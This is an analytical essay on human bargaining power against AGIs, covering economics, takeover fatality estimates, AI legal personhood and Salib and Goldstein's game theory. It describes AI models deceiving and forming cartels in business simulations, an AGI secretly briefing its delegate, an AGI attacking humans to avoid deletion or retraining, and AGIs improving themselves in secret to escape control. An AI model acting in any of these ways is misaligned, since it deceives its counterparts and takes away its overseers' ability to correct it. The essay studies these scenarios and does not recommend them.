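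If an AGI can build agents cheaply, its commitment to a stubborn delegate is also less believable. A buyer who refuses to pay 90 might expect the AGI to replace the delegate with a more flexible one the next day. The AGI would have to convince the buyer that it won't build another, perhaps by promising to pay a third party a large sum if it does.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a way to limit the damage in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). Suppose each delegate will insist on a price of either 70 or 90, and a seller's delegate that insists on 90 meets a buyer's delegate that insists on 70. Their principals could agree in advance to trade at 80 whenever this happens, but instruct the delegates to bargain exactly as if deadlock still meant no deal. Without that instruction, neither delegate would have much reason to give way. Bargains that would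 have ended at 70 or 90 still do, and each side now gains 20 from a deadlock. Neither principal can end up worse off, and they don't have to predict how the delegates will bargain.

The proposal doesn't make the split fairer. If the AGI's delegate would have got 90 from the human's delegate without the proposal, it still gets 90 with it. Both principals must also be able to check the delegates' instructions. Otherwise, the AGI could secretly tell its delegate about the fallback price of 80. That delegate would then have little reason to concede, while the human's delegate would still fear losing the sale.

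### Generations that arrive faster than people adapt

Suppose people need a year to learn how to deal with a new generation of AGI, and a new generation arrives every three months. By the time they have learned to handle one, it is four generations out of date. Their experience may not carry over to newer generations either. Andon Labs found in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely given up the deceptive tactics of earlier models and joined fewer cartels (*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, the tactics were back in another Claude model, which formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. A supplier who had learned to trust Opus 4.8 would have been wrong to trust the later model in the same way.

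Successive generations of machines have already traded on stock markets. When new information changes a share's value, offers at the old price are briefly out of date, and the first trader to accept them makes a profit. High-frequency trading firms build ever faster systems to be first. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), by Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim, examines price gaps between a futures contract and a fund that both track the same American share index. The typical gap lasted 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 and 7 thousandths in 2011, but the typical profit from each gap hardly changed, so faster machines took profits from slower ones without making those profits any larger.

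Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill measured the races in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022). Their data from the London Stock Exchange included failed attempts to trade, so they could see the losers as well as the winners. Each share in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest listed British companies, had about one race a minute. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, which is at least 20,000 times shorter than a human reaction. They made up about a fifth of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

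People have no chance of winning such a race, but it costs them little. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races act like a tax of about 0.005% on trading, or 50 pence on a £10,000 trade. That adds up to around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

This supports the earlier conclusion that each new generation has less to gain on price alone, but it is a poor guide to long contracts such as business loans. A share is a standard product with a public price, and an ordinary investor can buy one without negotiating with the fastest trader. Human engineers also built the trading systems, and exchanges could change the rules between generations. If AGIs designed their successors without people, there might be less time to change the rules.

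### Rivals and disobedient agents

Even an AGI with thousands of copies can't charge much to a customer who can buy from another AGI, as long as the two keep undercutting each other. The experiments give some reason to expect undercutting between systems that differ in patience or in the data they see, but less reason to expect it between systems that differ only in ability. If AGIs build most of the new agents, competing sellers may be descendants of the same system.

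The AGI might also lose control of what it makes. A delegate that can't accept less than 90 in cash would turn down 89 in cash plus a repair contract worth 20, unless the AGI had allowed for such offers. Giving the delegate more judgement avoids this mistake but makes its behaviour harder to predict. A copy of the AGI poses less risk because it starts with the same goals, although different instructions and experiences could still lead two copies to act differently. With a thousand agents, faults that are rare in any one of them would occur often. An AGI might build fewer or simpler agents to avoid such losses.

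An agent that escapes its maker's control may still be harmful to humans. It might spread because it is good at getting itself copied.

### Agents that spread instead of serving

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) shows how this could happen without anyone losing a negotiation. In their model, firms use machines whose software divides output between goods for people and new machines that run the same software. In the efficient economy, each machine makes one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to people. If a small error in the software makes a few machines produce slightly more than one replacement each, those machines multiply faster than the others and leave less for people.

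If buyers could see exactly what the software does, they would pay less for the faulty machines, and firms would stop using them. But if buyers have only a noisy measure of how a machine performs, then the smaller the fault, the less likely they are to notice it, and the less it lowers the price when they do. Very roughly, a 10% fault gives the machines a 10% advantage and a 1% penalty, while a 1% fault gives them a 1% advantage and a 0.01% penalty. So small faults spread, and further faults build on them. Ely and Szentes prove that unless the software is perfectly transparent, in the only stable outcome machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

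People in the model lose because they can't tell which machines serve them best, even though they own all the firms and the electricity supply and no machine ever outwits them. The same difficulty appeared on a small scale in Project Deal, where many people preferred the weaker agent's results.

However, the model's extreme conclusion depends on the assumptions that the machines reproduce with their faults intact and that nobody can step in to stop them. Today's AI companies decide which model to copy, test it first and can withdraw it later, so a faulty copy does not automatically pass its fault to the next generation. These checks would disappear if AGIs chose and built their successors without people.

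A small fault would need many generations to spread to most machines. If one machine in a thousand has a fault that leads it to build 1% more replacements than the rest, its descendants make up about 13% of all machines after 500 generations and 95% after 1,000. A thousand generations take 1,000 years if each lasts a year, but only about 19 years if each lasts a week.

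## Would humans keep anything to bargain with?

The people in Ely and Szentes's model end up with nothing because their machines stop producing for them. People could also lose their bargaining power by having nothing left to sell that an AGI would buy. Most people sell their work. An AGI that did every kind of work better than people might still pay them for it because of comparative advantage, which the economist David Ricardo explained in 1817.

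### Trading with a party that is better at everything

Suppose an AGI can draft 100 contracts or inspect 10 machines in an hour, while a human can draft 1 contract or inspect 2 machines. The AGI is better at both. But in the time it takes to inspect one machine, the AGI could draft 10 contracts, while the human could draft only half of one. The human therefore has what economists call a comparative advantage in inspecting.

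Both sides gain if, for example, the AGI pays the human 4 contracts for each inspection. The human spends an hour on two inspections and receives 8 contracts, instead of the 1 they could have drafted. The AGI saves 12 minutes, drafts 20 contracts in that time, hands over 8 and keeps 12.

Any payment between 1 and 20 contracts for the human's hour would benefit both sides. The theory doesn't determine how they divide the gain, as Econlib, an economics website, points out. A single AGI employer could offer barely more than 1, but if many AGIs compete for inspectors, they bid the payment up to nearly 20, because each would rather pay 19 than lose 20 contracts' worth of its own time. Competition between AGIs could therefore give the human almost the whole gain, however badly the human negotiates.

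### What a copy costs

The AGI pays for inspections because its own time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself, the copy can do the inspections while the original goes on drafting. Suppose the computing power for a copy costs $50 an hour. Two inspections take the copy 12 minutes and cost $10, so nobody will pay a human more than $10 for an hour of the same work. In general:

highest wage = hourly price of a copy × hours the copy needs to do one human hour's work

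If an AGI copy costs $10 an hour to run, a human inspector can earn at most $2 an hour. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, guesses in *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI* (2025) that an AGI would probably cost well under $0.10 an hour to run. At $0.10, the human inspector could earn at most $0.02 an hour.

Ricardo's theory still holds at that price. A contract is now worth only a tenth of a cent, so the human still does better by inspecting than by drafting. Under the theory, the human is better off trading than not trading, but may still earn too little to live on.

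### Byrnes's trilemma

Whether copies would become that cheap is disputed, and Byrnes shows that two well-established economic principles give opposite answers. One is that extra workers don't push wages down for long, because people find new productive things to do. The other is that extra demand for a manufactured product doesn't keep its price up for long, because companies build more factories and learn to make it more cheaply.

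An AGI is both a worker and a manufactured product. If the principle about workers holds, AGIs always find more profitable work, so the chips, electricity and robots they run on stay expensive, and people can earn a living alongside them. If the principle about products holds instead, those inputs become cheap and human wages fall too low to buy enough food.

Byrnes describes the outcome as a race between companies making more AGI labour whenever it is expensive and AGIs finding new uses for it whenever it is cheap. If neither process reaches a limit, the world economy grows by far more than 100% a year. This contradicts a third principle, that economies don't grow at anything like that speed. People can't consistently believe all three principles, although Byrnes thinks many economists try to.

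The trilemma doesn't show which principle fails. One reader also objected that the price of a chip could fall as a share of the whole economy but stay high when measured in rice or houses. In the discussion, Byrnes expected human labour to lose, arguing that a superintelligent chief executive would not pay extra to hire a moody seven-year-old when it could run another copy of itself. That comparison assumes that an AGI can replace people in nearly all work, which people who expect new human jobs deny.

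### Why wages might hold up

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, describes an economy in which the principle about workers wins. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, assumes that AGI can do any work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing without limit. Some work, such as producing energy, is a bottleneck, meaning that the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, such as arts and crafts, is supplementary. AGI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, at least in part. If all work is a bottleneck, output becomes:

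*Y* = *A* × (*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power needed to replace every human worker, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker who would take 5 units to replace earns 5*A*. Supplementary work that AGI leaves to people pays less than this, because otherwise it would be worth automating.

In this model, *A* does not fall as *Q* grows, because doubling computing power lets the economy do twice as much of everything. Wages therefore level off, while labour's share of income falls towards zero. If *H* is 100 and *Q* grows from 100 to 9,900, workers' share of income falls from half to 1%, while their wages stay the same.

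More capable successors don't necessarily change this. If a successor needs half as much computing power for every kind of work, each chip produces twice as much, so its price doubles. Replacing a worker then takes half as many chips at twice the price, so the worker's wage stays the same.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, as long as labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. Workers could in principle form a zone without AGI and work exactly as they used to. If they could produce more there than they earn outside, moving them in would raise total output. A competitive economy has already made every change that raises output, so total wages outside the zone must be at least as high as what workers would produce inside it. The zone is therefore an outside option that workers have as a group when they bargain.

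The guarantee covers only the total, so workers with a particular skill can still lose heavily. Restrepo finds that if progress depends on better algorithms, their pay drops suddenly when AGI masters the last task that only they could do. If progress depends on the supply of chips instead, wages change gradually and people have time to move to other work.

According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that AGI won't automate most human work because that work isn't important enough. The chapter itself states only that much of today's work "may never be automated".

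### Land, energy and the landless

A zone without AGI needs land and energy, which AGIs also want. Restrepo accepts that the guarantee fails if they are scarce.

Suppose output is the square root of land times workers, and landowners and workers each receive half of it. With 100 plots and 100 people, output is 100, and each worker and each plot earns 0.5. Adding 9,900 AGI copies, each as productive as a person, raises output to 1,000. Each worker's earnings fall tenfold to 0.05, while each plot's rise tenfold to 5. If a successor then doubles each copy's productivity, human wages fall by another 29%.

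People as a group still gain if they own all the land. Their income from wages and rent rises from 100 to 505, which agrees with a point Restrepo makes in a footnote. But someone who owns no land loses 90% of their income. The landowners could rescue the landless by reserving plots for a zone without AGI. However, each landowner earns ten times as much by renting to AGIs, so even without wanting to harm anyone, they rent out the land that workers need as an outside option.

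Restrepo thinks the danger is limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. This is easier to believe about energy than about land where people want to live. Wages hold up if AGIs keep finding profitable uses for more chips and the supply of land and energy keeps pace. If copies become cheap compared with food and housing, wages collapse unless people have other work that copies can't replace.

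### Ants

These models assume that an AGI would pay for what it wants. Some people doubt that a very powerful AI would bother to trade with humans, since humans don't trade with ants. In *We Don't Trade With Ants* (2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace answered that ants could do useful work, such as cleaning pipes or looking for leaks inside walls. Grace estimated that feeding a million ants would cost about $3 a day, and that for $5 they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria. People don't hire ants because nobody can explain the job to an ant or strike a deal with one. An AGI could talk to people, so the analogy fails.

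Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's model as a formal version of this argument, since even an AGI has better uses for some of its time. But Grace acknowledges that ants can do things people can't, whereas an AGI may eventually be able to do everything people can. Any hope for trade would then depend on an AGI's time remaining scarce, which again depends on the price of a copy.

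People could also offer to get out of the way. If removing a family from their house by force would cost an AGI 100, it would pay them at most 100 to leave, even if the house were worth 1,000 to them. A successor that was better at using force would pay less.

### Sunlight

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that superintelligent AIs would not leave Earth alone just because the solar system has plenty of room. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up that fraction of the sunlight to keep Earth lit. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77, and his wealth is no reason to expect him to give that amount to a stranger.

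People couldn't buy sunlight from a superintelligence unless they could use it to make something worth more to the superintelligence than what it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky points out that Ricardo's law of comparative advantage assumes everyone continues to exist and work. It didn't save horses from the glue factory when cars arrived, because feeding a horse can cost more than its work is worth.

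Someone who refuses a bad offer for a machine normally keeps the machine, which protects them in bargaining. But if someone's land is worth more to an AGI than their labour, they can refuse an offer and keep the land only if something stops the AGI from taking it.

Readers of the essay objected to the example because Arnault has given tens of millions to charity, and because people would be asking to keep something they already have, which is a more modest request than asking for a gift. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt argues in more detail that keeping people alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. An AI that cared about people even slightly might therefore spare them.

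Greenblatt guesses that there is about a 70% chance that AIs would care slightly about humans and that this would be enough to stop the expansion itself from killing most people. But AIs might also kill many people while seizing power, or compete with one another too intensely to spare anyone. Overall, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader who found the reasoning sensible put the chance that the AIs would care even a little at no more than 10% to 15%, so these numbers reflect personal judgement more than evidence.

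Yudkowsky replies that a rich mind spends money on what it wants, and that being rich does very little to make it want humans to survive. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the website of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, adds that an AI could have drives similar to curiosity or conservationism and still satisfy them in ways that are bad for people.

Yudkowsky's sunlight essay assumes that the superintelligence is indifferent to people and that nobody can stop it. He acknowledges that the essay refutes only the argument about the size of the solar system. If other AGIs would punish the superintelligence for taking the sunlight, it would have a reason not to. Greenblatt's hopeful outcome does little for human bargaining power. People would survive because an AI was a little kind, and they would have nothing to offer if it changed its mind.

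### What people could still sell to one another

If AGIs obey the law, people whose ordinary labour has lost its value can still sell what buyers prefer to get from a human. Chess fans still watch human players, although computers have beaten the best of them for decades. Restrepo expects that people will also still want humans in hospitality and live performance.

Byrnes objects that these jobs only move money from one person to another. Suppose people spend 60% of their income on things that independent AGIs make, and the AGIs buy nothing from people. Of every $100 that people start with, $40 is left after one round of spending, $16 after two and about $1 after five. People then have to sell their property to keep buying. If people own the AGIs, the $60 comes back to them as profit. These jobs therefore need customers with another source of wealth, such as shares or welfare payments.

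### How property could change hands without theft

Suppose people and independent AGIs start with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows by 5% a year while the AGIs' grows by 15%. After 20 years, people would hold about 14% of the total, and after 40 years, less than 3%.

The people's fortune has grown to 2.65 times its original size in the first 20 years, and nobody has stolen anything or broken a contract. The AGIs might just invest better, or save more because they don't eat, retire or raise children. If people spend 3 percentage points of their 5% return on living costs, their share after 20 years is only 8%.

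Having a smaller share of a larger total may not matter for food or clothes, which AGIs could make very cheaply, but it does matter for anything in fixed supply, such as land. Total wealth in the example has grown 9.5-fold after 20 years. If land prices have risen as fast, the people's fortune buys only 28% as much land as at the start. Those who already own a home can keep it, but the AGIs can offer them more for it each year.

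The example leaves out several things that would help people. They could buy shares in the AGIs' businesses, earn 15% too, and keep half of the total. But an AGI with plenty of money has no need to sell shares, and one that knows its business better than the buyers would prefer to sell when the price is too high. Competition between AGIs would also reduce their returns, and once AGIs owned most of the economy, their wealth couldn't grow much faster than the economy as a whole.

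The example also leaves out taxes. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes corporations run by AIs, and considers the objection that they would accumulate resources and hasten the loss of human power. It replies that governments could redistribute the money, perhaps mainly to people who lose their jobs, and that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Salib and Goldstein, whose proposal to let AGIs own property would make the two fortunes legally possible, could give the same reply. This reply assumes that human votes would still decide what governments do when AGIs own most of what can be taxed.

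### Hanson's case for law

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009) that people should worry more about whether future machines obey a shared law than about the machines' values. Someone choosing a country to retire to looks for a place with affordable goods where nobody will rob them, rather than studying surveys of the inhabitants' values. Hanson thinks that once machines are vastly more capable than people, humanity will be like a retiree, with few skills to offer but with savings that could buy a comfortable life in a very rich world.

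The law would protect retired people because the AGIs would also use it among themselves. An AGI that wants courts to defend its factory against other AGIs has a reason not to weaken those courts by seizing a human's house. One of Yudkowsky's readers made a related argument, that a superintelligence which destroyed the species that created it would look untrustworthy to any other superintelligence it met.

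AGIs that build better AGIs may strengthen this argument. An AGI that expects more capable successors will soon be the weaker party, so it has its own reason to want a law that protects the property of the weak. It would not have this reason if it expected to hand everything to a successor with the same goals.

The weakest step in Hanson's argument is the inference that a law AGIs need among themselves would also include people. Yudkowsky mentions the European settlement of the Americas, where settlers took land from people whose labour was worth less to them than the land. The settlers had property law and courts, but used them with one another. Pensioners are also safer than Hanson's analogy suggests, because they can vote and because workers expect to grow old themselves, whereas no AGI expects to become human.

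Even an honest legal system might struggle if AGIs were far more capable than people. Another of Yudkowsky's readers asked whether a society could respect the property rights of dogs when nobody could confirm that a dog had made a deal without being defrauded of everything it owned. People understand ownership far better than dogs do, but some contracts are already too complex for anyone to check.

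### Institutions that no longer need people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) doubt that laws and governments would go on protecting people. Their paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* explains that people keep the economy and the state serving their interests by voting, choosing what to buy, and doing the work on which firms and governments depend. As AI replaces that work, people could lose influence as voters and consumers as well as workers, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

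David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in an interview with Robert Wiblin that democracy spread because of competition rather than moral progress. Countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power had stronger armies and more productive economies. If AI does the producing and the fighting, that advantage disappears.

People might also drop out of business without losing a negotiation. Kulveit and colleagues quote a scenario by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell in which companies prefer to deal with fully automated companies, which close deals faster. An AGI that needs parts on Friday night may have bought them elsewhere before a human supplier answers on Monday. Critch and Russell imagine automated industries eventually sustaining one another without human customers or suppliers, which would leave people with nobody to bargain with.

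The position paper *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) likens a government funded by taxes on AI to one funded by oil, which has little reason to look after its citizens. It gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and says that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia, which spends heavily on its citizens but gives them very little say in how the country is run, so it illustrates lost power better than poverty. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has stayed one, so a government that doesn't need its people's labour can still answer to them.

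The hardest claim in the argument to establish is that institutions would stop serving people they no longer need. Democracies spend enormous sums on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners' votes count because the officials, soldiers and taxpayers around them are also human, and nobody has seen whether those votes would still count if AGIs filled those roles.

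*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these scenarios still depend on misaligned AI, and finds them much less worrying than AIs that deliberately seek power. If every citizen had a loyal AGI, it could warn them that they were losing influence while their votes still counted. But a warning is not enough if any country that slows down to protect its people falls behind its rivals. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these accounts also assume uninterrupted AI progress. A ten-year pause between two generations of AGI would give voters several elections in which to respond.

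### The few who own the AGIs

The AGIs in the example of the two fortunes are independent. If people owned them instead, humanity as a whole would lose nothing, but a few thousand shareholders could own 86% of the wealth. Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that the danger is this elite, and that the fear of AI escaping human control distracts from it. Throughout history, the owners of capital have needed other people's labour. Once AI and robots can replace that labour, Carvalho argues, the owners will have a reason to undo reforms such as public education, and no reason to support a universal basic income.

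People might also make themselves easier to replace. Carvalho expects many to stop learning difficult skills if AI is going to outdo them anyway, so human ability would fall while AI's rose. Studies of comparative advantage usually assume that human ability stays the same. In the earlier example, a human who can inspect only one machine an hour instead of two earns half as much, whatever a copy costs.

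Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but extreme outcome. Part of it depends on a few companies staying far ahead of their competitors, since rivals with similar systems would push down the price of AI and spread the gains. But mutual dependence could disappear even without a monopoly, because a thousand competing AGI owners might still have no use for anyone else's labour.

The owners might still share some of their income. Suppose the world economy grows to ten times its present size and they receive 99% of the income. A tenth of their share would be about as much as the whole world earns today. As with Yudkowsky's $77, generosity would cost them relatively little, so the outcome depends on whether they want to be generous. There is more reason to hope for this from human owners than from an indifferent superintelligence. Many rich people give money away, and governments have long experience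 of taxing them. Owners also die, and their heirs may make different choices.

### Would it be a catastrophe?

People who agree on the facts could still disagree about whether an outcome is a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) says that humans could remain numerous and prosperous while permanently losing any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes. It counts this as permanent disempowerment only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence. By this standard, holding 14% of the wealth is not a catastrophe as long as people can still vote to tax the other 86%, but permanently losing that vote would be, even if everybody lived in comfort.

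Hanson would be content with something close to the comfortable version, in which people live on their savings in a world that others run. Kulveit and colleagues regard a lasting loss of human influence as an existential risk. Carvalho cares a great deal about whether the comfort reaches everyone, and who decides that it should. They also disagree about whether comfort without influence would last. People whose savings depend on somebody else's courts would have no way to object if those courts began to rule against them.

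Human bargaining power is probably greatest early on, while AGIs still need people to run chip factories and power stations and to give them legal permission to operate. People could trade this work and permission for a guaranteed share of everything that AGIs later produce. An AGI that needed the deal would readily promise 10%, but the promise would be worth something only if it still held after the AGI stopped needing people and also bound any successors it built.

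## Could an AGI, or an AGI made by another AGI, be a party to a contract?

People could hold an AGI to a promise about its future profits only if a court would enforce the promise. Courts enforce contracts only between parties that the law recognises, and the law does not currently recognise AI systems as parties. Linarelli argued in 2019 that contract law itself is not the obstacle.

### Judging a party by its conduct

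English and American courts decide whether two parties have agreed by looking at what they said and did, not at what they privately thought. Linarelli quotes the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote that even if twenty bishops testified that a party had meant something unusual by his words, a court would normally hold him to their usual meaning. Linarelli compares this approach to Alan Turing's 1950 test, which a machine passes if a person exchanging written messages with it and with a human can't reliably tell which is which. Both tests depend only on outward behavior, so an AGI that makes offers, haggles, accepts and performs like a competent trader would pass the courts' test, whether or not it understands anything.

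The rules on mental capacity are similar. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American law, people with a mental illness can escape a contract if they couldn't reasonably understand it. The main evidence is how they behaved. They can lose the right to escape if the terms were fair, the other side didn't know about the illness, and the parties have already carried out the contract. Linarelli concludes that nothing in contract law prevents an AGI from being a party.

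One objection is that a method for detecting agreement can't settle who is able to agree. Linarelli replies that outward conduct is part of what makes a contract exist, not just evidence of one. But the conduct doesn't show whose contract it is. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a motorist took a ticket from an automatic machine at an English car park. The Court of Appeal treated the machine's readiness to take customers as an offer by the garage, and nobody suggested that the motorist had a contract with the machine. By the same reasoning, even if an AGI negotiated flawlessly, that would show only that its owner had a contract.

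An AGI would also need legal recognition, and Linarelli argues that being artificial shouldn't rule this out, since corporations are artificial too. To decide whether an AGI deserves recognition, he borrows a test from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon and asks whether people could reasonably refuse to accept AGIs as contracting parties. He thinks they could if AGIs lacked a human-like grasp of exchange. Besides pursuing its own interests, an AGI would have to consider those of the particular person it was dealing with, see the deal from a neutral standpoint, and share the group norms from which contract law developed.

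Linarelli allows an AGI to simulate these qualities instead of having them, which weakens the safeguard. A court that judges by conduct can't distinguish an AGI that values fair dealing from one that will imitate fair dealing until cheating benefits it more. Human traders can pretend too, but an AGI, unlike a person, can be replaced with a redesigned version every few months.

The test of outward agreement applies equally well to an AGI that another AGI built, because it doesn't depend on who made the party. Scanlon's test is harder to apply, because people might have good reason to accept one generation and reject the next, given that honesty in Andon Labs' simulations didn't reliably carry over from one Claude model to another.

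### Where the law stands in late 2026

For now, courts treat AI systems as tools of the people and companies that use them. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that customers could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. Nearly every American state has a statute under which two programs can form a contract without anyone reading the terms, but the parties are the people or companies using the programs.

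Some American states have tried to stop AI systems from ever becoming legal persons. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports that such bills have appeared in 12 states since 2022 and counts four enacted bans, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Only the Idaho and Utah laws clearly forbid the state to grant personhood. North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and passed a general definition of "person" instead, according to Liebman's *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026). Tennessee's law, from April 2026, also relies on a definition. The legislation tracker FastDemocracy summarises it as excluding AI, software and "any type of machine" from the meaning of "person" in the state code.

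Utah's ban is the most thorough. The Utah Legislature's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids any governmental entity to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, plants, weather or astronomical objects, among others. It defines legal personhood to include the rights and obligations of "a person other than an individual", so a Utah court could not give an AGI even the limited status of a company. The Nonhuman Rights Project argues in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that the law is vague and unconstitutional, and the case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March, but AI Frontiers did not include it in its September list of enacted laws.

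These laws have little immediate effect, since AI systems had no legal rights to lose. They mainly stop judges from recognising AI personhood on their own initiative. None expires automatically, as The Regulatory Review points out, but a later legislature could repeal any of them. The European Parliament has already changed its position once, away from personhood. In 2017 it asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most advanced robots, but in 2020 it said that AI systems have no legal personality.

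### A company with nobody in it

An AGI might not need legal personhood if it could control a company that has it. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern described a way to do this in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A person sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement that commits the company to do whatever a program decides, and then resigns as its only member. The company can still own property and sign contracts, but only the program makes its decisions. Many American states dissolve a company that has had no members for 90 days, so the plan might need a workaround, such as two companies that own each other.

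Linarelli thinks American law may let an automated system operate such a company but not create one. But one company can set up another, so an AGI that wanted to give its successor a company would need human help only to create the first.

State bans on AI personhood may not stop an AGI from contracting through a corporation it runs. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't address whether something that isn't a person can run a corporation. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because it conflicts with the legal status of corporations that operate through AI.

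In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), Lynn LoPucki warned that companies controlled by algorithms would be dangerous. A company's legal identity can conceal the algorithm that controls it, and governments often don't know who controls the companies they register. If one country cracked down, the company could move its registration to another. LoPucki expected such companies to be most successful in crime, because they would have no human controller to punish.

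### Why give an AGI rights at all?

Salib and Goldstein base their case for giving AGIs contract, property and tort rights on human safety. They imagine an AGI whose goals differ from its owner's and that could defeat humanity but isn't certain to. The owner wants to delete or retrain the AGI, which has an incentive to prevent this. Each side can either attack, by trying to disable the other permanently, or leave it alone. The first number in each cell is the AGI's payoff and the second is humanity's.

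| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AGI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AGI leaves them alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AGI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AGI either way, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

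Threatening the AGI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects deletion. Giving it only a right not to be deleted might help, but Salib and Goldstein find this fragile. If humans still make the AGI work for them but treat it better, so that it gets 1,500 of the 5,000 and they keep 3,500, the AGI prefers obeying to fighting, and humans prefer this to leaving it alone. But if the total is 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split works. The AGI needs at least 1,000 to make obeying as good as fighting, which leaves humans at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone.

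An agreement not to attack wouldn't help either, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose many small contracts, such as computing power in exchange for a vaccine. Each trade gives each side 3, and a court can enforce it. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking. The AGI also needs property rights, so that no one can take what it earned, and the right to sue for injuries, so that people can't threaten it instead of offering a trade.

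Salib and Goldstein ignore discounting, and write that including it would generally just require more trades. This is true only if the discounting is slight. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later one is worth a fraction δ of the one before, an endless series is worth 3 ÷ (1 − δ), which exceeds the 5,000 from attacking only if δ is above 0.9994. If there is a one in a thousand chance after every trade that the AGI stops needing people, the whole series is worth 3,000 on average, and attacking is better. These payoffs are illustrative, and real trades could number in the billions, so what matters is the total value of the trade compared with what an attack would win. An AGI that expected a successor to make people useless within a year would have little reason to value the trade after that.

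Trade also has to be worth far more than an attack if neither side trusts the other. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even with contracts, since a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. If peaceful trade is worth 5,001, a side should choose it only if it is more than 99.9% sure that the other will too. If trade is worth 10,000, being 17% sure is enough. This is one reason they want humans to grant the rights early, before AGIs are dangerous. Humans would lose money by sharing profits with an AGI that they could still force to work for nothing, so sharing them would be a credible sign that humans meant to cooperate.

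### Would the AGIs end up owning everything?

A common objection is that AGIs with property rights would soon own nearly everything, perhaps through the slow accumulation described earlier. Salib and Goldstein reply that comparative advantage could still make people very rich, as long as the resource AGIs are short of is one people don't need to live, such as advanced chips. If AGIs are short of energy instead, the model no longer implies that people would be protected.

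Salib and Goldstein also want the rights to come with duties. The law could forbid AGIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. Ordinary damages would not enforce these duties, because an AGI that secretly made itself more capable might not yet have harmed anyone. They would instead base the penalty on how much the violation helped the AGI escape control. Fines become possible because an AGI with money and contracts has something to lose. But fines would work only on AGIs that governments could still overpower, and Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would not change the behaviour of an AGI strong enough to defeat humanity without much loss to itself.

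Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, is more cautious. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), he accepts that most legal systems could create a new category of person for AI systems, but finds that the usual arguments don't show that they should. Many of these arguments compare AI systems to companies but also rely on the unstated idea that machines that resemble humans deserve human status. Salib and Goldstein avoid this confusion by basing their argument on payoffs rather than on whether an AGI is conscious or deserves anything, though nobody has measured those payoffs. Chesterman's caution seems sensible for today's systems, which their owners can still switch off.

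### Who answers for an AGI's offspring?

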